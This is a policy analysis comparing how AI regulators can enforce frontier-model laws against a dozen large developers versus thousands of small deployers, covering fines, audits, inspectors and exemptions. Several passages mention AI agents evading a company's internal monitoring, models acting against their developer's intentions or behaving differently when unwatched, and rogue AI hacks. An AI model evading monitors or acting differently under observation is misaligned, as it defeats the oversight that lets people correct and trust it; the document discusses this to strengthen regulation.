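The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, including app stores, to give reasons for removing content and, unless they are small, to handle complaints about removals. An AI authority could similarly require large vendors to name the term a customer broke, allow time to correct the breach unless applicants faced serious harm, and let the customer appeal to the authority. Each appeal would take up officials' time, but officials would also learn how the vendor was interpreting the law.

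## How enforcement differs for a few large developers

An authority may never list every firm that ranks job applicants with AI, but it can name nearly every company that trains the most powerful models. California's law on these "frontier" models covers only those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that in October 2025 outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded this figure, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. It expected other major laboratories to follow soon. The number of companies is probably still no more than about a dozen.

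The table compares them with small deployers such as the 20-person recruitment agency.

| | Small deployers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | Thousands, mostly on no official list | Perhaps a dozen, soon on public lists in New York and Illinois |
| Detection | Probably below 1% a year | Nearly certain for a missing document, probably low for a hidden risk |
| Ability to pay | Often less than the fine that would deter them | Far more than any fine in the state laws |
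| Repeat contact | About once a century if inspectors visit 1% a year | At least every three months |
| Expertise | The firm and the inspector may both know little about the tool | The developer knows far more than the authority |
| Bargaining power | Slight, except through trade associations | Considerable, in court and while legislators write the law |
| Harm per violation | Modest for each person, but often hundreds of people | Usually none, with a small chance of a catastrophe |

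### The rules in December 2026

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, one tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce severe risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, test models, impose fines, and require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market.

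Three American states have passed very similar laws. Their main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Each developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks. The text of California's SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Every three months, the developer must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models inside the company.

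| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Enforcement since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Training threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
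| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under the EU's code of practice, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
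| Who can seek or impose it | European Commission | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

New York adds a register of large developers. Under the amended text of the RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that lists its owners and contacts. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The state will publish a list of the developers that have filed and charge them the cost of running the scheme. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the Department of Financial Services has opened registration, with a deadline of 1 January 2027.

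In November 2026, the attorney general announced a new unit to lead enforcement of the act. According to FingerLakes1.com's *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026), the office is still building the team, which will also deal with digital fraud, data security and chatbots that endanger children. The unit will therefore have to divide its time between frontier developers and much more common complaints.

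Illinois goes furthest in checking compliance. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to assess whether it has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the bill text (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), the auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can also restrict note-taking. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

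But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did before the trial there. An auditor that writes a harsh report may lose one of only a dozen possible clients. The audit also covers compliance with the act, and a company can comply fully with a weak framework.

### A fine of 0.2% of revenue

The maximum fine for a first violation of the RAISE Act is $1 million. For a developer with annual revenue of just over $500 million, that is 0.2% of revenue, or less than 18 hours' worth. The recruitment agency's maximum fine under the EU AI Act is 3% of its turnover, a share 15 times as large.

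At a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $100,000. Even if detection were certain, the fine alone would justify spending at most $1 million a year on compliance, which might pay for a few safety researchers. The fine for a later violation is up to $3 million, or 0.6% of revenue. If the developer withheld four quarterly summaries and a court counted each as a separate violation, it could owe $10 million, or 2% of revenue.

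These shares shrink as developers grow. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, $1 million is 0.01%, or about 53 minutes' revenue. The EU's maximum rises with revenue, so for that company it is $300 million.

American legislators had considered larger fines. Amendments to California's SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. New York first passed its act with fines of $10 million and $30 million, then cut them to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The reductions fit the idea that large developers can influence a law before anyone enforces it, although New York was also aligning its act with California's.

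Developers may also hope that the state laws will not last. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the federal government has actively opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. A company that thinks the state laws will probably be overridden has less reason to fear a penalty that might take years to be imposed.

### Missing documents and hidden risks

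Anyone with a web browser can see whether OpenAI has published a safety framework. The chance of detecting a failure to publish is therefore close to 100%, as it is for an unreturned self-certification form. Publishing a document also costs little, so a $1 million fine may be enough to deter violations.

A developer can produce a document that leaves out the risk that matters. Suppose a developer's summary understates what its most capable model can do. The authority has a 20% chance of seeing the underlying test results, a 30% chance of recognising the problem in them, and a 50% chance of proving a violation. The chance of detection is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 3%, and the expected penalty is $30,000. Proving a violation is hard because all three states excuse false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

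The problem is worst for models that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a public release produces user complaints, news coverage and tests by researchers, none of which depend on the developer's honesty. Internal use produces no such signals. It may also be riskier, because staff often work with versions that have fewer safeguards, and may let these models change the company's code or start training runs.

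California and New York require only summary reports on internal use, and Kwon and Casper find that neither state has an independent way to check them. The laws also let developers define when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. A company might assess a model in January, then retrain it or connect it to new tools every day in February. If it treats each change as immaterial, the state may hear nothing until the next quarterly summary, by which time the model could be much more capable. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it arrives.

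Developers can also reduce the risk of a violation by promising less. All three states can fine a company that breaks its own framework, so a specific commitment, such as pausing a project after a certain test result, creates a liability that a vague one does not. The laws limit this somewhat by requiring a company to publish and justify any material change. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable argument for letting developers write their own rules at first, but it is weaker if no official can judge whether those rules are adequate.

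An incident can escape notice because a legal definition excludes it, just as it can when a company conceals it. In August 2026, California's attorney general announced a formal investigation of a hack involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and then subpoenaed OpenAI (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Yet SB 53, California's AI safety law, did not cover the hack. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, calls this a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

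Before passing SB 53, legislators narrowed several categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Loss of control over a model, for example, counts only if it kills or injures somebody. A company can therefore lawfully leave many near misses unreported, even though an authority could learn from them without anyone being harmed.

### What close access to one company reveals

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI in October and November 2026. The reviews are an early example of what an inspector with good access might find.

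Outside researchers tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor AI agents working inside the company, and found ways an agent could evade it. No published framework would have revealed these gaps. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. METR examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against the company's intentions. METR thought the claim was probably right, but more because the models' abilities were limited than because of Anthropic's safeguards. It thought less well of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing evidence that was not public.

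Evaluators with close access can therefore check whether a safeguard works as described and whether private evidence supports a public claim, but they are much less able to rule out a hidden danger. METR, for example, was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk at Anthropic. An inspector who finds no fault in a saw guard can be fairly sure it is sound, but nobody yet has a comparable test for a model that might behave differently when it is not being watched.

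The reviews also depended on the companies' cooperation. In November, METR used internal data to study how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence from the published version, citing the safety concern that the details could help other developers speed up. A public authority with legal powers could see such evidence without the company's permission, though it might also be unable to publish it.

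### Pressure other than fines

A developer may fear losing customers more than it fears a fine. Suppose the company with $500 million in revenue earns a fifth of it in the EU. If the Commission made the company withdraw its model for one month, the company would lose about $8 million in sales, eight times New York's fine for a first violation, and some customers would not come back.

The RAISE Act does not explicitly authorize anyone to seek an injunction, a court order to stop. But it forbids an unregistered large developer to operate in New York, and it preserves remedies under other state laws, which let the attorney general ask a court to stop a business from persistently breaking the law. Such orders are a weak threat because they are drastic. A judge would hesitate to switch off a model that thousands of businesses rely on just because its developer filed a form late, and the developer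 knows this. Ayres and Braithwaite made the same point about regulators that have only one severe sanction. A narrower order, such as one stopping a single internal project until the company has tested its model, would be easier to obtain and so a more credible threat.

Publicity has no such threshold. If investors value a developer at $20 billion, bad news that lowers its value by 0.1% costs them $20 million. Large business customers and the researchers whom developers compete to hire also read about official investigations, while the recruitment agency's clients seldom do. There have been too few enforcement cases to measure how much a safety violation would hurt a developer.

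The state laws use publicity sparingly. They exempt incident reports from public records requests, and officials will publish only anonymised totals, beginning in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Confidentiality encourages frank reports and protects security, but customers may be unable to tell a developer that reports a serious incident from one that has none.

Legislators can apply pressure too. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* reports that California's attorney general and a state senator have introduced a bill to slow the development of AI. The prospect of a stricter law gives the whole industry a reason to avoid scandals, although each company gains most if it leaves the good behavior to its competitors.

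### Where one more inspector should go

The argument for focusing on developers starts with the size of the possible harm. A single incident that meets the states' definition of a catastrophe could cost over $1 billion or injure more than 50 people. With about ten companies to watch, one inspector could spend five weeks a year on each, or read all 40 of their quarterly summaries with some care. No inspector could cover 10,000 deployers nearly as closely.

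The argument for focusing enforcement on deployers is that employers, landlords and lenders make most of the decisions about individuals, such as who gets a job, a flat or a loan. An official who reads developers' safety frameworks will not find the applicants who never received an explanation. These harms are also happening now, whereas the catastrophe that the frameworks address may never occur.

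A rough calculation can help decide whether to assign an inspector to small deployers or large developers. At the pace of the US workplace safety agency, an inspector would make about 34 visits a year. Under the earlier assumptions, each visit to an agency like the one with 20 staff benefits 400 applicants, so a year's visits benefit 13,600. If the benefit is worth $50 to each applicant, the inspector produces $680,000 of value a year. To match this, an inspector of developers would have to reduce the yearly chance of a $1 billion catastrophe by 0.068 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,500.

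Nobody can measure a change that small. Someone who thinks such a catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening each year will easily believe that a competent inspector could achieve the reduction, but someone who puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 will think it impossible, because the inspector would have to remove more risk than exists. The $50 is equally open to dispute, since an applicant's loss may range from nothing for a missing letter to a year's pay for an unlawful rejection.

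How much an extra inspector helps also depends on how many there already are. Among 10,000 deployers, one inspector's 34 visits a year raise the chance of inspection by 0.34 percentage points. At a maximum fine of €60,000, this adds at most €204 to the penalty the agency can expect to pay, compared with €6,000 for compliance. Inspections alone would make compliance cheaper than the expected penalty only at about 1,000 visits a year, which would take roughly 30 inspectors. With fewer than that, an extra inspector mainly helps the applicants of the firms visited.

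With developers, the first few specialists probably matter most. An office can't tell a good summary of a model's test results from a bad one unless someone there can interpret the results, and one such person can check the summaries from every company. A tenth specialist who can read only the same summaries would add little. After the first few hires, a legal right to see the underlying evidence would help more than extra staff. The OpenAI test took two researchers three weeks, about as long as two workplace inspectors would need to complete four visits between them, so even deep access to a developer doesn't take much staff time.

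This suggests filling a handful of specialist posts first and then assigning additional inspectors to deployers. Enforcement for the two groups need not always draw on the same budget. In the EU, different authorities supervise developers and deployers, and New York and Illinois charge developers for the cost of administering their laws. If a New York office cost $5 million a year and ten developers shared it equally, each would pay $500,000, at most 0.1% of its revenue. People with the right skills are scarcer than money, and the developers are trying to hire them at much higher salaries.

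### The dispute over exempting small firms

California's legislature wanted to monitor the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

The three state laws require any company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations to report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue. But the main fines apply only to large developers, so a company with revenue of $400 million faces no fine under these acts if it fails to report. Thresholds based on computing power also have gaps. The Carnegie Endowment notes that California's threshold would have missed the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which were far easier to hijack than similar American models in US government tests.

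The best economic argument for exempting small deployers is that much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Reading the law, writing a procedure and training somebody take about as long for 200 applicants as for 2,000. If this costs €6,000 a year, it comes to €30 per applicant for the recruiter who works alone and €3 for the 20-person agency. If the duties are worth €10 to the average applicant, they are worth more than they cost only at firms with more than 600 applicants a year.

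Weak enforcement strengthens the argument for an exemption. If hardly anyone checks, only conscientious recruiters will pay the €6,000, whereas an exemption would at least treat them and their less scrupulous competitors alike.

However, exempting small firms would leave most AI users outside the law and encourage avoidance. A large employer could pass its screening to several exempt agencies, and a firm with 60 staff could split into two firms of 30. The frontier laws prevent such splitting by counting affiliates' revenue together, and a law for deployers could do the same with staff.

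An exemption also gives firms a reason to stay small. Many French labour rules begin at 50 employees, and in 2016 the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen reported an unusual cluster of French firms just below that size. Suppose an AI law begins at 50 employees and costs €6,000 a year, and each extra worker adds €4,000 to annual profit. A firm with 49 staff would lose money by hiring one more person and would have to hire two to come out ahead. If compliance cost €30,000, it would have to hire eight. The effect on hiring therefore depends on how much the duties cost at the threshold, and the fairly light duties in Colorado's new law would distort hiring much less than a full risk-management programme.

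The $500 million revenue threshold should cause less of this avoidance, because few fast-growing developers would give up sales to avoid publishing a framework. They are more likely to keep a training run just below 10²⁶ operations, although the laws make that harder by counting fine-tuning as well as the original training.

Staff numbers are a poor guide to harm, since a recruiter with five employees can use AI to reject 50,000 people. A threshold based on the number of people affected would fit the purpose better and would still spare a shop that hires twice a year. But it would be harder to verify, because payroll records show how many people a firm employs, while only the firm and perhaps its software vendor know how many applicants it ranked. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology, when it reviews the frontier thresholds each year, to consider whether outsiders can verify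 which companies are covered and whether a company can tell in advance if it will be.
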